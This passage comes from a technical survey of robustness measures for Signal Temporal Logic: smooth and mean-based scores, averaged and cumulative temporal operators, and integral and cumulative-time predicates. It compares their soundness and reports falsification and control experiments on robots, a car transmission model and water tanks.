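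The proof that a positive smooth score implies satisfaction starts with the margins of single conditions and works up to the whole formula. Suppose the smooth score of each subformula is at most its exact score. The smooth min or max of those smooth scores is at most their exact min or max, which is at most the exact min or max of the exact scores. The smooth score of the whole formula is therefore at most its exact score, so if it is positive, the exact score is too. Negating a score that is too low gives one that is too high, so Gilpin and colleagues first rewrite each formula to apply "not" only to single conditions. Any STL formula can be rewritten this way if the grammar also has a "release" operator, the counterpart of "until" under negation.

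The score is sound only for positive values, which prove that the signal satisfies the requirement. A negative value can occur even when the requirement is met. For example, five margins of 0.1 under "always" score −0.061 at k₁ = 10. For falsification, an engineer can maximise the score of the negated requirement, since a positive result then proves a violation. The perturbation guarantee also holds for positive scores, because the exact score is at least as large as the smooth one.

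Gilpin and colleagues also prove that the measure is asymptotically complete. For any trajectory, formula and tolerance ε > 0, the smooth score is within ε of the exact score once k₁ and k₂ are large enough. A trajectory with a positive exact score will therefore have a positive smooth score at some sharpness, but at any fixed sharpness some satisfying trajectories may score negative. Asymptotic completeness does not guarantee that a gradient search will find a satisfying trajectory if one exists.

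Unlike the log-sum-exp maximum, the weighted average can fall when one of its terms rises. The gradient that Gilpin and colleagues derive shows that this happens when the term is more than 1/k₂ below the smooth maximum, because the term gains weight and pulls the average down. With k₂ = 2, terms of 1 and −1 score 0.964, while terms of 1 and −0.5 score 0.929. In an "eventually", progress at a time step far behind the best one can therefore slightly lower the trajectory's score.

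In their simulations with k₁ = k₂ = 2, a robot that had to visit a target and then a goal reached each one quickly and stayed for several extra steps, which the exact score would not have rewarded. With k₁ = k₂ = 10, a robot found a route through a narrow tunnel that it would have missed with a score that strongly understates small clearances.

Gilpin and colleagues then compared three scores on a robot task with 11 time steps and random starting positions. They gave each method 20 runs or 100 seconds, whichever allowed more runs, and judged the resulting trajectories by their exact scores.

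| Score maximised | Mean exact score | Standard deviation | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin measure, k₁ = k₂ = 1 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 11.9 |
| Log-sum-exp | −0.120 | 0.336 | 11.9 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −5.467 | 1.240 | 0.5 |

The Gilpin measure did best, but this is one small scenario. The arithmetic-geometric mean score, which keeps the correct sign but is not smooth everywhere, ran in different software with a different solver. Gilpin and colleagues warn that this makes the times incomparable, and it may have affected the scores too. The sharpness was also low. At k₁ = 1, an "always" over 11 steps can understate the exact score by up to ln(11), about 2.4, far more than the 0.174 the method achieved. At such settings, the smooth score can guide the search, but the result has to be checked with the exact score.

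### Generalised means

Another way to make a smooth score is to replace min and max with functions that keep their signs but need not be close to them in value. The power mean of a set of positive numbers is the average of their p-th powers, raised to the power 1/p. It equals the ordinary average at p = 1, tends to the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and tends to the minimum as p goes to −∞. In *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour and colleagues use power means to define a family of scores with adjustable parameters.

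Uzun and colleagues combine two generalised means so that the result is smooth and has exactly the same sign as the minimum. With equal weights, their "and" of n scores y₁, …, yₙ is √A − √B, where

A = ( εⁿ + max(y₁, 0)² × … × max(yₙ, 0)² )^(1/n)

B = ( εᵖ + (1/n)( min(y₁, 0)^(2p) + … + min(yₙ, 0)^(2p) ) )^(1/p)

Here p is a positive whole number and ε is a small positive constant. If every yᵢ is positive, B equals ε and A exceeds ε, so the score is positive. If any yᵢ is negative, the product in A is zero, so A equals ε, B exceeds ε, and the score is negative. The "or" is the same function with the signs of its inputs and output reversed. Uzun and colleagues prove that the measure is sound and complete at every parameter setting, not only in a limit, and that its gradient is continuous.

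When ε is negligible, the score of a satisfied "and" is close to the geometric mean of its terms. One margin of 0.1 and four of 0.8 then score about 0.53. The gradient weight of each slack step is 0.13, compared with 0.0009 under log-sum-exp at β = 10. The tight step has a weight of 1.06, eight times that of a slack step. The weights are inversely proportional to the margins, so they decline much more gently than the exponential weights of log-sum-exp.

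While any term is violated, all the violated terms contribute to the gradient and the satisfied terms contribute nothing. With p = 1, the safe run past the obstacle scores higher (−2.12) than the colliding run (−2.26), but a colliding run that raised its goal margin to −2 would score −2, above the safe run.

As with other mean-based scores, the size of a positive score is not a guaranteed margin. The formula also squares each term, so its gradient fades to zero as the last violated term approaches zero, over a range set by √ε. A small ε makes this range narrow, but the range lies exactly where a trajectory goes from violating the requirement to meeting it. This is one form of a more general conflict between soundness and smoothness.

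## Averaged temporal operators that reward acting early

Smoothing changes how a score combines its terms and applies the same rule to every requirement. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) keeps min and max and extends the logic instead. Its averaged STL (AvSTL) adds averaged versions of "eventually", "always", "until" and "release", written with a bar on top, to the ordinary operators. An engineer can then directly require that something happen within 10 seconds, and the sooner the better.

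### The average of the best value so far

Ordinary "eventually", F[a,b] φ, scores the highest value that φ reaches in the window. Averaged "eventually", F̄[a,b] φ, tracks the best value reached so far and averages it over the window:

ρ(F̄[a,b] φ, t) = 1/(b − a) × ∫ ρ(F[a,τ] φ, t) dτ, with τ running from a to b

F[a,τ] φ is ordinary "eventually" with its window cut short at τ, so the integral is the area under a graph of the best score so far against time τ. Suppose a trajectory's margin jumps from below zero to h at time s and never goes higher. If values below zero count as zero, the area is a rectangle of height h and width b − s, and the score at time 0 is h(b − s)/(b − a).

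The table applies this to a robot that has to enter a region within 10 seconds.

| Trajectory | Ordinary "eventually" | Averaged "eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Enters at 2 s with margin 1 and stays | 1 | 0.8 |
| Enters at 2 s with margin 1 and leaves at 3 s | 1 | 0.8 |
| Enters at 8 s with margin 1 and stays | 1 | 0.2 |
| Enters at 8 s with margin 4 and stays | 4 | 0.8 |

Arriving earlier or going deeper into the region raises the score, so a late arrival with a large margin can match an early one with a small margin. Staying in the region does not raise the score. The best value so far never falls, so the robot that leaves after one second scores the same as the one that stays.

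Similarly, averaged "always", Ḡ[a,b] φ, averages the worst value so far, and averaged "until" averages the scores of ordinary "until" over windows that end later and later. For a window with no end, Akazaki and Hasuo define each averaged operator to equal the ordinary one, so speed is rewarded only when the requirement has a deadline. They prove that the average for a finite window tends to the ordinary score as the window grows, because any fixed delay takes up a shrinking share of the window.

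Averaging only partly removes locality. If a margin climbs gradually, every moment when it reaches a new high affects the score, but moments when it is below an earlier peak do not. Masking between subformulas remains, because "and" and "or" are still computed as a minimum and a maximum. Mehdipour and colleagues criticise AvSTL for keeping these non-smooth operations.

### Why one number is not enough

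An average can mix values from before and after φ comes true. Suppose a condition must hold at some time in a two-second window, and its margin is −3 for the first second and 1 for the next. The best margin so far is then −3 followed by 1, which averages −1. A single-number score would therefore be negative even though the trajectory meets the requirement, so it would not be sound. The robot in the first worked example has the same problem. It reaches the charging station at step 2, but its best station margin so far averages −1.6.

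In falsification, the search stops as soon as the score is zero or below and returns the trajectory as a counterexample, so this error would make it report a fault in a system that had behaved correctly.

Akazaki and Hasuo therefore compute two scores. Positive robustness, ρ⁺, replaces every negative margin with 0, and negative robustness, ρ⁻, replaces every positive margin with 0. The rules for min, max and averaging apply to each score separately, and "not" swaps the two scores and changes their signs. The two-second examples below show the result for both averaged operators.

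| Margins | Requirement | Met? | Single average | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, then 1 | averaged "eventually" | yes | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3, then −1 | averaged "always" | no | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

("Met?" refers to the ordinary version of the operator.) For a formula without averaged operators, at most one of the two scores is nonzero. With averaging, both can be. A positive ρ⁺ for averaged "eventually" proves that φ came true within the window, but a negative ρ⁻ shows only that φ was false at first. For averaged "always", a negative ρ⁻ proves a violation, but a positive ρ⁺ shows only that φ held for some initial stretch. An engineer who needs φ to hold throughout a window must therefore keep an ordinary "always" in the formula. Haghighi and colleagues later split their cumulative robustness into two scores in the same way.

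### Sooner, a little late, and for longer

Akazaki and Hasuo use the new operators to express three kinds of preference that engineers often leave out of a formula. One is expeditiousness, or acting as soon as possible. Their example is an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking:

G( heavy braking → F[0,10] airbag )

The airbag variable is 1 once the airbag has fired and −1 before, so an airbag that fires after 1 ms and one that fires after 9.99 ms both score 1. Replacing F with F̄ gives them positive scores of 0.9 and 0.001. The outer "always" is still an ordinary minimum, so in a run with several episodes of heavy braking, the slowest response determines the score.

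A second pattern adds a penalised extension to a deadline. The formula F[0,T] φ ∨ F̄[T,T+δ] φ gives full credit for arrival by time T and reduced credit for arrival during the extra time δ. With T = 5 ms and δ = 5 ms, an airbag that fires at 3 ms or 4.9 ms scores 1, while one that fires at 7 ms scores 0.6 and one that fires at 9 ms scores 0.2.

Persistence, or holding for as long as possible, is written G[0,T] φ ∧ Ḡ[T,T+δ] φ. Suppose a gearbox that shifts into first gear must stay there for 50 ms, because frequent shifts wear out the gears. The engineer would probably prefer it to stay longer. With δ = 10, a gearbox that leaves first gear after 45 ms has a positive score of 0, one that leaves after 53 ms scores 0.3, and one that stays for 60 ms or more scores 1. Staying longer raises the score only because the engineer added the averaged "always".

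### How the new formula relates to the old one

Akazaki and Hasuo prove that their replacements for falsification stay close to the original requirement. Replacing F[a,b] φ with F̄[a,b] φ where it occurs outside any "not" never raises the formula's positive score, because the average of the best value so far cannot exceed the best value. Any trajectory that breaks the original requirement therefore still has a positive score of 0 under the new formula, so the search loses no counterexamples.

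Conversely, if the original formula has a positive score with some deadline earlier than b, the new formula also has a positive score. So a trajectory that the search returns with a score of 0 is a real counterexample unless it meets the requirement only at the very end of the window. Replacing G[a,b] φ with the persistence formula works the same way. A trajectory on which φ holds until b and fails immediately afterwards meets the original requirement but scores 0 under the new formula.

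These two replacements can only lower the positive score, so they also preserve the perturbation guarantee. If the new formula scores r > 0, the min-max score of the original is at least r. The deadline pattern loosens the requirement, so it doesn't preserve the guarantee. The airbag that fires at 7 ms has a positive score of 0.6 although it missed the original 5 ms deadline.

### Falsification experiments on a gearbox

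To test whether the extra information helps a search, Akazaki and Hasuo replaced the scoring program in S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox for falsification, with one that handles AvSTL. They used the new program for both the ordinary and the averaged formulas.

The system was a model of a car's automatic transmission from *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015). It has 69 blocks, including lookup tables and a gear-shifting controller, and its inputs are the throttle and the brake. Each trial used at most 1000 simulations. The table shows what the search had to find to break each requirement and the mean time over all trials, including failed ones.

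| Behaviour to find | T (s) | Successes, ordinary | Successes, averaged | Mean time, ordinary (s) | Mean time, averaged (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine stays below 2000 rpm for T | 20 | 100/100 | 100/100 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| | 30 | 81/100 | 98/100 | 82.5 | 46.1 |
| | 40 | 32/100 | 81/100 | 162.9 | 110.9 |
| Engine stays between 3500 and 4500 rpm for T | 10 | 45/100 | 74/100 | 209.1 | 154.3 |
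| Car reaches fourth gear within T | 4 | 0/20 | 17/20 | 166.9 | 94.0 |
| | 4.5 | 11/20 | 20/20 | 122.9 | 40.3 |
| | 5 | 18/20 | 20/20 | 71.8 | 17.6 |
| Car never stays in third gear for T | 1 | 14/20 | 20/20 | 132.0 | 36.3 |
| | 2 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| Car changes gear again within T of a gear change | 0.8 | 2/20 | 12/20 | 402.5 | 349.1 |
| | 1 | 19/20 | 20/20 | 155.6 | 57.8 |
| | 2 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 11.8 | 26.9 |
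| Speed exceeds 85 km/h within T, engine stays below 4500 rpm | 10 | 12/20 | 12/20 | 141.4 | 149.0 |
| | 12 | 17/20 | 20/20 | 72.2 | 85.7 |

The largest gains came on hard requirements about gears, because a gear is either engaged or not, so the min-max score doesn't show how close a run came to breaking the requirement. For example, to break "not in fourth gear from 0 to 4 seconds", the search must find a run that reaches fourth gear within 4 seconds, and every run that fails to do so scores exactly 1. The persistence formula adds an averaged "always" from 4 to 10 seconds. With it, a run that first reaches fourth gear at 9 seconds scores 0.83 and one that reaches it at 5 seconds scores 0.17, so the scores now show which run is closer to a counterexample.

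Hoxha and colleagues give another reason why gear requirements are hard to break. The speed and throttle determine when the controller changes gear, so changes in them affect the gear sequence only after a delay. In their lecture slides *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhart and Sprunger also note that optimisers work poorly with scores based on discrete variables.

Averaging also helped where the ordinary score was already graded. On the 40-second engine requirement, it raised the success rate from 32 to 81 percent. The ordinary score depends only on the highest engine speed in the window, whereas the averaged score is also lower the later the engine crosses 2000 rpm. Averaging also raised the success rate on the requirement about the 3500 to 4500 rpm range, although its successful trials took longer, with a mean of 87 seconds against 56 for the ordinary formula.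 The search with the ordinary formula succeeded in fewer than half its trials, and every failed trial used all 1000 simulations.

On easy requirements, averaging helped little or slowed the search. At T = 20, both searches always kept the engine below 2000 rpm, and the one with averaging took slightly longer. When the car had to change gear again within 2 seconds, both searches always succeeded, but the one with averaging took more than twice as long. It needed a mean of 43 simulations instead of 27, and each simulation took longer.

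On the combined speed and engine requirement, averaging did not change the success rate at T = 10. At T = 12 it succeeded in three more trials out of 20, which could be chance, and took longer on average. Masking by units may be part of the reason. The formula joins the speed and engine conditions with "or", so an engine term in the hundreds of rpm can hide the speed term, averaged or not.

The results come from one model, and the ordinary score gave the search almost no guidance on the gear requirements. The results are good evidence that credit for near misses in time helps on those requirements. They don't show that averaging is better than other scores that give this credit, such as time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

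### Computing the average in linear time

A requirement such as the airbag rule applies averaged "eventually" at every moment of the run. Rescanning the whole window for each moment would take time proportional to the square of the number of samples, so Akazaki and Hasuo adapt a faster method that Donzé, Ferrère and Maler developed for ordinary STL. The program slides the window from the end of the signal to the beginning and stores only the steps at which the best value so far rises.

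Suppose the stored steps are 2 and then 5, and the next sample on the left is 3. The 2 can no longer be the best value so far, so the program deletes it and stores 3 and then 5. It also drops steps past the right end of the window. Ordinary "eventually" needs only the last stored value, here 5. The averaged version needs the area under the steps, which the program updates by adding and subtracting rectangles. Each sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the total work is proportional to the number of samples.

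This works for signals that stay constant between samples and for formulas that do not nest one averaged operator inside another. Averaging turns a piecewise-constant score into a piecewise-linear one, and averaging again would produce curves, whose peaks and crossings are much harder to find. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

Akazaki and Hasuo report no big difference in the time per simulation between the two kinds of formula. Their totals support this for four of the six requirements. For the other two, on staying in third gear and on changing gear again, each simulation took roughly 40 to 50 percent longer with averaging.

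### Choices the designer has to make

An averaged formula is a different requirement from the original, and the designer has to decide by hand which "eventually" operators should reward speed. Speed is clearly desirable for an airbag, but a robot that scores more for reaching a doorway early is also rewarded for hurrying through a crowded room. If the robot must also stay at its destination, the designer has to specify that, because averaged "eventually" gives full credit to a robot that touches the region and leaves.

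The user also chooses the length of the extension, δ. In the gear experiments, Akazaki and Hasuo ended the averaged window at 10 seconds for reaching fourth gear and at 5 seconds for repeated gear changes. A run that reaches fourth gear only after 10 seconds scores 1, the same as one that never does, so a short extension gives no guidance to a search that starts far from success. With a longer extension, each second of progress changes the score less.

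The designer must also check that averaging suits the condition. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that an arithmetic mean is wrong for "always", where one moment close to violation should count heavily. With averaged "always", how much such a moment counts depends on when it comes. If the margin is 5 over 10 seconds except for one brief dip to 0.1, the score is 0.59 when the dip comes at 1 second and 4.51 when it comes at 9 seconds. The ordinary "always" gives 0.1 in both cases. Depending on timing is reasonable when the end of a persistence requirement is optional extra time, but not for a safety limit, where a late near-collision is as dangerous as an early one.

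## Sums and plain averages over time

AvSTL averages the best or worst value so far, and only for the operators an engineer has marked. Two other scores keep the ordinary formula and combine the margins from different time steps directly. Discrete average space robustness replaces the minimum in "always" with an average, and cumulative robustness replaces the maximum in "eventually" with a sum.

Whether a sum or average preserves the verdict depends on the operator it is applied to. "Always" fails if its condition fails at a single step, but in an average, many good steps can outweigh that failure. "Eventually" needs only one good step, so a sum that counts bad steps as zero can include further good steps without changing the verdict.

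### Averaging "always" and "until"

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, designed their score for controllers that have little time to compute each decision. Write A(φ, t) for the score of φ at step t. Conditions, "not", "and", "or" and "eventually" follow the min-max rules. Two operators change:

| Operator | Min-max score | Discrete average space robustness |
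|---|---|---|
| G[a,b] φ | smallest ρ(φ, t′) in the window | average of A(φ, t′) over the window |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | max over arrival times t′ of min( ρ(φ₂, t′), smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) up to t′ ) | max over arrival times t′ of ½ ( A(φ₂, t′) + average of A(φ₁, t″) up to t′ ) |

The robot in the first worked example had wall margins of 3, 1.5, 2, 0.5 and 2.5. Its "always" scores 1.9 under the new rule, compared with 0.5 under min-max. If the robot came too close at step 3, with a margin of −0.5, the average would still be 1.7, so a positive value does not imply that the trajectory meets the requirement.

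"Until" has a similar weakness. Suppose a robot must keep clear of a wall until it reaches a goal. At every step, its clearance margin is 5 and its goal margin is −3. The score is ½(−3 + 5) = 1, although the robot never reaches the goal.

Negative values of A are more informative because they prove a violation, as long as "not" applies only to single conditions. In that case, A is never below the min-max score, since an average is never below its smallest term. With the Gilpin measure, only positive values are conclusive.

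The new rule also gives different scores to equivalent formulas. "Always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ", but the score of the first is now the average and the score of the second is still the minimum, because "eventually" keeps its maximum. Varnai and Dimarogonas avoid such mismatches by deriving both operators from a single rule for "and". Lindemann and Dimarogonas instead restrict their controller to formulas in which the mismatch cannot arise.

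### Constraints that restore the verdict

Lindemann and Dimarogonas do not rely on the score to decide whether a plan is correct. For "always f(x) ≥ 0", their controller solves this problem:

maximise the average of f(x(t′)) over the window, subject to f(x(t′)) ≥ 0 at every t′ in the window.

For "until", the constraints require φ₁ to hold at every step up to the arrival time and φ₂ to hold at the arrival time. Any plan that meets the constraints satisfies the requirement, so the average only has to rank plans that are already correct. However, the constraints allow margins of exactly 0, which give no protection against a disturbance.

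The constraints for "until" and "eventually" need a known arrival time, so the controller uses a simplified score that fixes this time, t₁, before the optimisation starts. Fixing t₁ removes the maximum from the scores for both operators, and the score for "eventually φ" becomes A(φ, t₁).

An algorithm picks the times. If a robot must visit two places, each between steps 5 and 15, the algorithm assigns the visits to different steps, because the robot may be unable to be in both places at once. For a repeating requirement, such as "from every step, visit the place 5 to 15 steps later", a visit every 11 steps, starting at step 15, is enough, since each window is 11 steps long and so contains a visit. The algorithm may report an error even though a workable schedule exists, or it may return a schedule that the robot cannot physically follow. In the second case, the controller can relax the constraints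 and look for a plan that violates them as little as possible.

If the times are fixed, the system and margins are linear, and the formula contains no "or", the problem is a convex quadratic program. Any local optimum of such a program is also global, and standard solvers find it quickly. To handle the minimum in "and", the program adds a variable u, requires u to be at most each of the two scores, and maximises u. For an "or", the controller solves one program per alternative in parallel and keeps the better result. This excludes plans that use one alternative at some steps and the other at the rest.

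The same device would work for the minimum in "always", with u constrained to be at most every margin in the window. The maximum in "eventually" and "until" is harder to handle, and the controller removes it by fixing the arrival times. A controller could therefore fix the times, use the min-max rule for "always" instead of the average, and still solve a convex program.

### What an average trades away

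A test with two water tanks shows how the objectives differ. A pump fills the first tank, which drains into the second. The water level in the first tank must be at least 1 from 144 to 216 seconds and from 372 to 444 seconds. The controller samples every 12 seconds, and the pump has a limited total budget.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas compared the results using two measures. The robustness degree is the smallest disturbance that changes the verdict. Their predicate robustness degree, for a satisfying trajectory, is the sum of all the positive margins that are relevant to the requirement.

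| Objective | Robustness degree | Sum of positive margins |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max score | 0.215 | 3.01 |
| Average, with constraints | 0 | 5.12 |

The two windows contain 14 samples, and 14 × 0.215 is 3.01, so the min-max plan must hold the level at the same margin at every sample. The averaging plan has a mean margin of about 0.37, but its level falls to the limit at 216 seconds, where an arbitrarily small disturbance can break the requirement. Between 150 and 200 seconds, the averaging plan can tolerate a larger disturbance than the min-max plan.

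Lindemann and Dimarogonas conclude that min-max may suit safety-critical systems better, while averages may suit systems whose constraints are mostly soft. The constraints alone do not change this conclusion, because they rule out violations that a high average could hide, but neither they nor the average require a gap between the worst sample and the limit. An engineer who wants to use the average and still guarantee a minimum margin could replace f(x) ≥ 0 with f(x) ≥ 0.1 in the constraints.

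### Three robots in real time

The larger test used model predictive control, in which the controller plans over a finite horizon, applies only the first input, and then plans again from the new state. Three simulated robots had to stay inside a 10-by-10 square, and each had to visit two areas repeatedly, always within 1 to 3 seconds. The formula contained 36 conditions, and the controller planned 45 steps ahead, each 0.1 seconds long.

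Over 100 steps, computing each plan took 0.076 seconds on average on a 2012 laptop, less than the time between samples. The resulting trajectory had a robustness degree of 0.324, and the width of the areas limits the degree to at most 1. With the constraints but no score to maximise, the degree was 0.005. BluSTL, a toolbox that uses mixed-integer programming for STL control, had not returned a result for the same problem after 30 minutes.

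These results show that the whole method is fast and that maximising the score helps, but they give less evidence about averaging. The robustness comparison was with a controller that had no preference among correct plans, not with one that maximised the min-max score. BluSTL had to choose when to make each visit, while the new controller received a fixed schedule. The averages also applied only to staying inside the square. The simplified score evaluates each visit at one scheduled step, so a robot gets no credit for lingering in an area.

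### Adding up the good steps in "eventually"

Lingering is what cumulative robustness rewards. Haghighi and colleagues keep a positive score ρ⁺ and a negative score ρ⁻, as Akazaki and Hasuo did, so that good and bad steps cannot cancel each other. The positive score of a condition is max(0, f(x(t))). "And" and "always" keep their minimum, and "or" keeps its maximum. "Eventually" becomes a sum:

ρ⁺(F[a,b] φ, t) = ρ⁺(φ, t+a) + ρ⁺(φ, t+a+1) + … + ρ⁺(φ, t+b)

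"Until" also adds up the scores of its possible arrival times instead of taking the highest.

The positive score is above 0 exactly when the min-max score is above 0. For "eventually", no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is positive if and only if at least one term is. Unlike the plain average in "always", this sum is never positive for a trajectory that breaks the requirement.

Haghighi and colleagues illustrate the gain with the requirement that a signal lie between 1 and 3 at some step from 0 to 10. Two signals pass through the middle of the range, so both have a min-max score of 1, but their positive cumulative scores are 2.5 and 7.5. Each step contributes at most 1, so the first signal must be inside the range for at least three steps and the second for at least eight.

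The example of a robot that has to enter a region within 10 seconds shows how the sum differs from averaged "eventually". The sums in the table use one sample per second, from 0 to 10 seconds.

| Trajectory | Min-max | Averaged "eventually" | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at 2 s with margin 1 and stays | 1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Enters at 2 s with margin 1 and leaves at 3 s | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Enters at 2 s with margin 1 and leaves at 5 s | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
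| Enters at 8 s with margin 1 and stays | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Enters at 8 s with margin 4 and stays | 4 | 0.8 | 12 |

Cumulative robustness increases with time spent in the region, so arriving early raises the score only if the robot stays longer. A robot that arrives early and leaves after three samples scores the same as one that arrives late and stays for three. A larger margin can also make up for less time in the region, so the late robot with a margin of 4 scores highest.

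The size of the score is no longer a guaranteed margin. A signal with a score of 7.5 cannot tolerate a disturbance of 7.5, because the allowed range is only 2 wide. Doubling the sampling rate also roughly doubles the score for the same movement.

Masking also remains, because "and" is still a minimum. In the first worked example, the robot's station margins were −7, −4, 0.8, 1 and 1.2, so "eventually" now scores 0 + 0 + 0.8 + 1 + 1.2 = 3. The wall requirement still scores 0.5, so the whole formula still scores min(0.5, 3) = 0.5. Staying at the station for another hour would not raise that score. The sum can even make masking worse, because the minimum discards the large values it produces. When "and" joins two "eventually" requirements, though, the minimum of the two sums rewards a trajectory for dividing its time between both regions.

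### Why "always" needs its own rule

Cumulative robustness also breaks the identity between "always φ" and "not eventually not φ". As in AvSTL, "not" swaps the two scores and changes their signs, so the positive score of "not eventually not φ" works out as

−ρ⁻(F ¬φ) = −( sum of ρ⁻(¬φ) ) = sum of ρ⁺(φ).

This sum is positive if φ holds at even one step, which is far too weak for "always". Haghighi and colleagues therefore treat "always" as a separate operator and forbid "not" in front of "eventually", so an engineer writes "always not φ" instead. The restriction doesn't limit what a formula can require, but software that rewrites formulas using the usual identities could change the score and therefore the verdict.

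### A search that has to start from success

The positive score is 0 for every trajectory that breaks the requirement, so it cannot guide a search toward one that meets it. The smoothed version replaces max(0, a) with (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βa)), where a is the margin and β the sharpness. This helps only when a trajectory is very close to meeting the requirement. At β = 10, its slope is 0.27 at a margin of −0.1 but only about 10⁻¹³ at a margin of −3. The negative score cannot replace the positive score, because it can be negative even when the trajectory meets the requirement.

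Haghighi and colleagues solve this with three searches in a row, all by gradient ascent:

1. Maximise the smoothed min-max score from a random start, and stop as soon as it is positive.
2. Starting from that plan, maximise the smoothed positive cumulative score until its gradient is nearly 0.
3. Reduce the cost of control, such as the distance travelled, and stop when the cumulative score falls to a chosen level ξ.

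A small ξ gives a low-cost plan that barely meets the requirement, and increasing ξ raises both the margin and the cost. Other methods often combine the score and the cost in a single objective. Haghighi and colleagues avoid this because reducing the cost could move the plan back into the flat region, where the score is constant and can't guide the optimizer out.

The first stage has the same faults as the min-max score, including masking. If the search gets stuck there, it never reaches the cumulative score. Haghighi and colleagues interpret a first stage that does not finish as proof that no plan can meet the requirement. With a gradient search, failure to finish does not prove this, because the search may have stopped at a local peak.

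Smoothing also weakens the soundness of the later stages, because the smoothed version of max(0, a) is positive even when a is negative. At β = 10, a margin of −0.1 contributes 0.03, so an "eventually" over 11 such steps scores about 0.34 although the condition never holds. Either the level ξ has to be well above such errors, or the designer has to check the finished plan with the exact score.

### Longer stays, and a test with noise

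Haghighi and colleagues first planned routes for two vehicles. Each had to visit one of two regions within 6 seconds, reach a destination within another 4 seconds, stay there for at least 2 seconds, and avoid an obstacle and the other vehicle. In the plotted routes, the vehicles arrive sooner and stay longer with the cumulative objective than with the min-max one, but the search took longer, 18.3 seconds rather than 13.4.

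The second system had two variables. At every step, x₁ grew by half of x₂, while x₂ kept 80 percent of its value and the controller added its input. The requirement was that, starting from every step from 0 to 15, x₁ enter both the range from 2 to 4 and the range from −4 to −2 within four steps. Both objectives produced plans that met this requirement. The cumulative plan kept x₁ inside the ranges for as long as possible, while the min-max plan passed through them and overshot three times.

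Haghighi and colleagues then added random noise with mean 0 and variance 0.1 to both variables and simulated the two control policies again.

| Objective used to make the policy | Runs simulated | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 328 | 44.9% |
| Min-max score | 273 | 10.5% |

They report a margin of error of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, using a Bayesian method. That looks too narrow for so few runs. The usual formula for a proportion gives about 5.4 percentage points for the first result and 3.6 for the second. The 34-point gap between the results is still far too large to be due to chance.

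Haghighi and colleagues suggest that adding up scores over time may cancel out some of the noise. A simpler explanation is that a longer stay leaves more steps at which x₁ can be inside the range. Mehdipour and colleagues make the same argument for surplus when they discuss brittle plans, and the test supports it for noise that changes from step to step. The test does not show that the cumulative score protects against a worst-case disturbance, and the better policy still failed more than half the time. The test also covers only one system and one policy per objective. Haghighi and colleagues present the result as a sign of potential and leave a controller with proven robustness to future work.

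### Writing the total into the requirement

A cumulative score expresses a preference for more, but it cannot state how much is enough. An engineer may need a robot to travel at least 2 metres inside a region, or a battery to receive a certain amount of energy. Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2021), in *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates*, add such totals to the language itself. An integral predicate is a condition on an accumulated quantity:

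∫ g(x(τ)) dτ ≥ c, with τ running from t+a to t+b

If a condition requires an integral over time from a to b to be at least c, its score is the integral minus c. The bounds a and b can be negative, so a condition can cover past time, as in "the vehicle has travelled at least 11 metres in the last 10 seconds". The min-max rules still apply to the rest of the formula.

Every moment in the window affects the score of an integral predicate, so this part of the formula has no locality. Here the engineer wants moments to compensate for each other, since a robot that stops for a second can make up the distance later. The sign of the score stays correct because the requirement is about the total. The size of the score has a different meaning, however, because an error of δ in g at every moment can change the integral by (b − a)δ. A longer window therefore needs a larger score to tolerate the same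 error.

Buyukkocak and colleagues planned a wildlife-monitoring route on which a robot had to stay in one region for 6 seconds and travel at least 2 metres there in each direction. Without the integral predicates, a route could satisfy the rest of the mission with less movement inside the region. Adding only the integral predicates raised the total control effort from 3.99 to 4.83 and made the mixed-integer solver take several times as long.

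They also give an example in which a cumulative score appears to return the wrong verdict. A signal has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and a small final value, and the requirement is that two consecutive values eventually add up to at least 3. The pair 1 + 2 adds up to exactly 3, so the integral predicate gives a score of 0, which they count as a pass. To state the same task with cumulative robustness, they put a cumulative score inside a condition and then apply "eventually" to it. The first four pairs score −1 each and the last scores 0, so the outer sum is −4, which suggests a violation.

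The −4 comes from adding the shortfalls, which the split into two scores prevents. Haghighi and colleagues' definition counts each shortfall as 0 in the positive score, so the total is 0, not −4. If the value 2 were 2.5, the last pair would exceed the threshold by 0.5, and both the integral predicate and the positive cumulative score would be 0.5. The example is a valid objection to sums that mix signs, but the better argument for integral predicates is that ordinary STL cannot put a score inside a condition, so the threshold of 3 needs new notation in any case.

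### Requiring a total duration

Some requirements limit the total time something happens rather than the total amount. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small generators to the power grid. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, whether in one episode or many. The paper adds an operator for such requirements, C[a,b]^τ φ, which requires φ to hold for at least τ time units in total within the window. Under the voltage rule, φ is "the voltage is below the limit", and it must hold for at least 59,998.4 of the 60,000 milliseconds in every minute.

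Other temporal logics can express cumulative time, although Chen and colleagues say they know of none. They note that signal convolution logic, an earlier extension of STL, can do it with a suitable weighting function. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) has conditions on the number of points at which a formula is true, which is nearly equivalent for evenly sampled signals. Even plain STL can express the requirement over a finite number of samples by listing every combination of steps that would be enough. "At least three of five steps" has ten such combinations. For the 600,000 samples in the voltage example, the list would be impossibly long, so the practical gain from Chen and colleagues' logic is a short formula and an efficient monitor.

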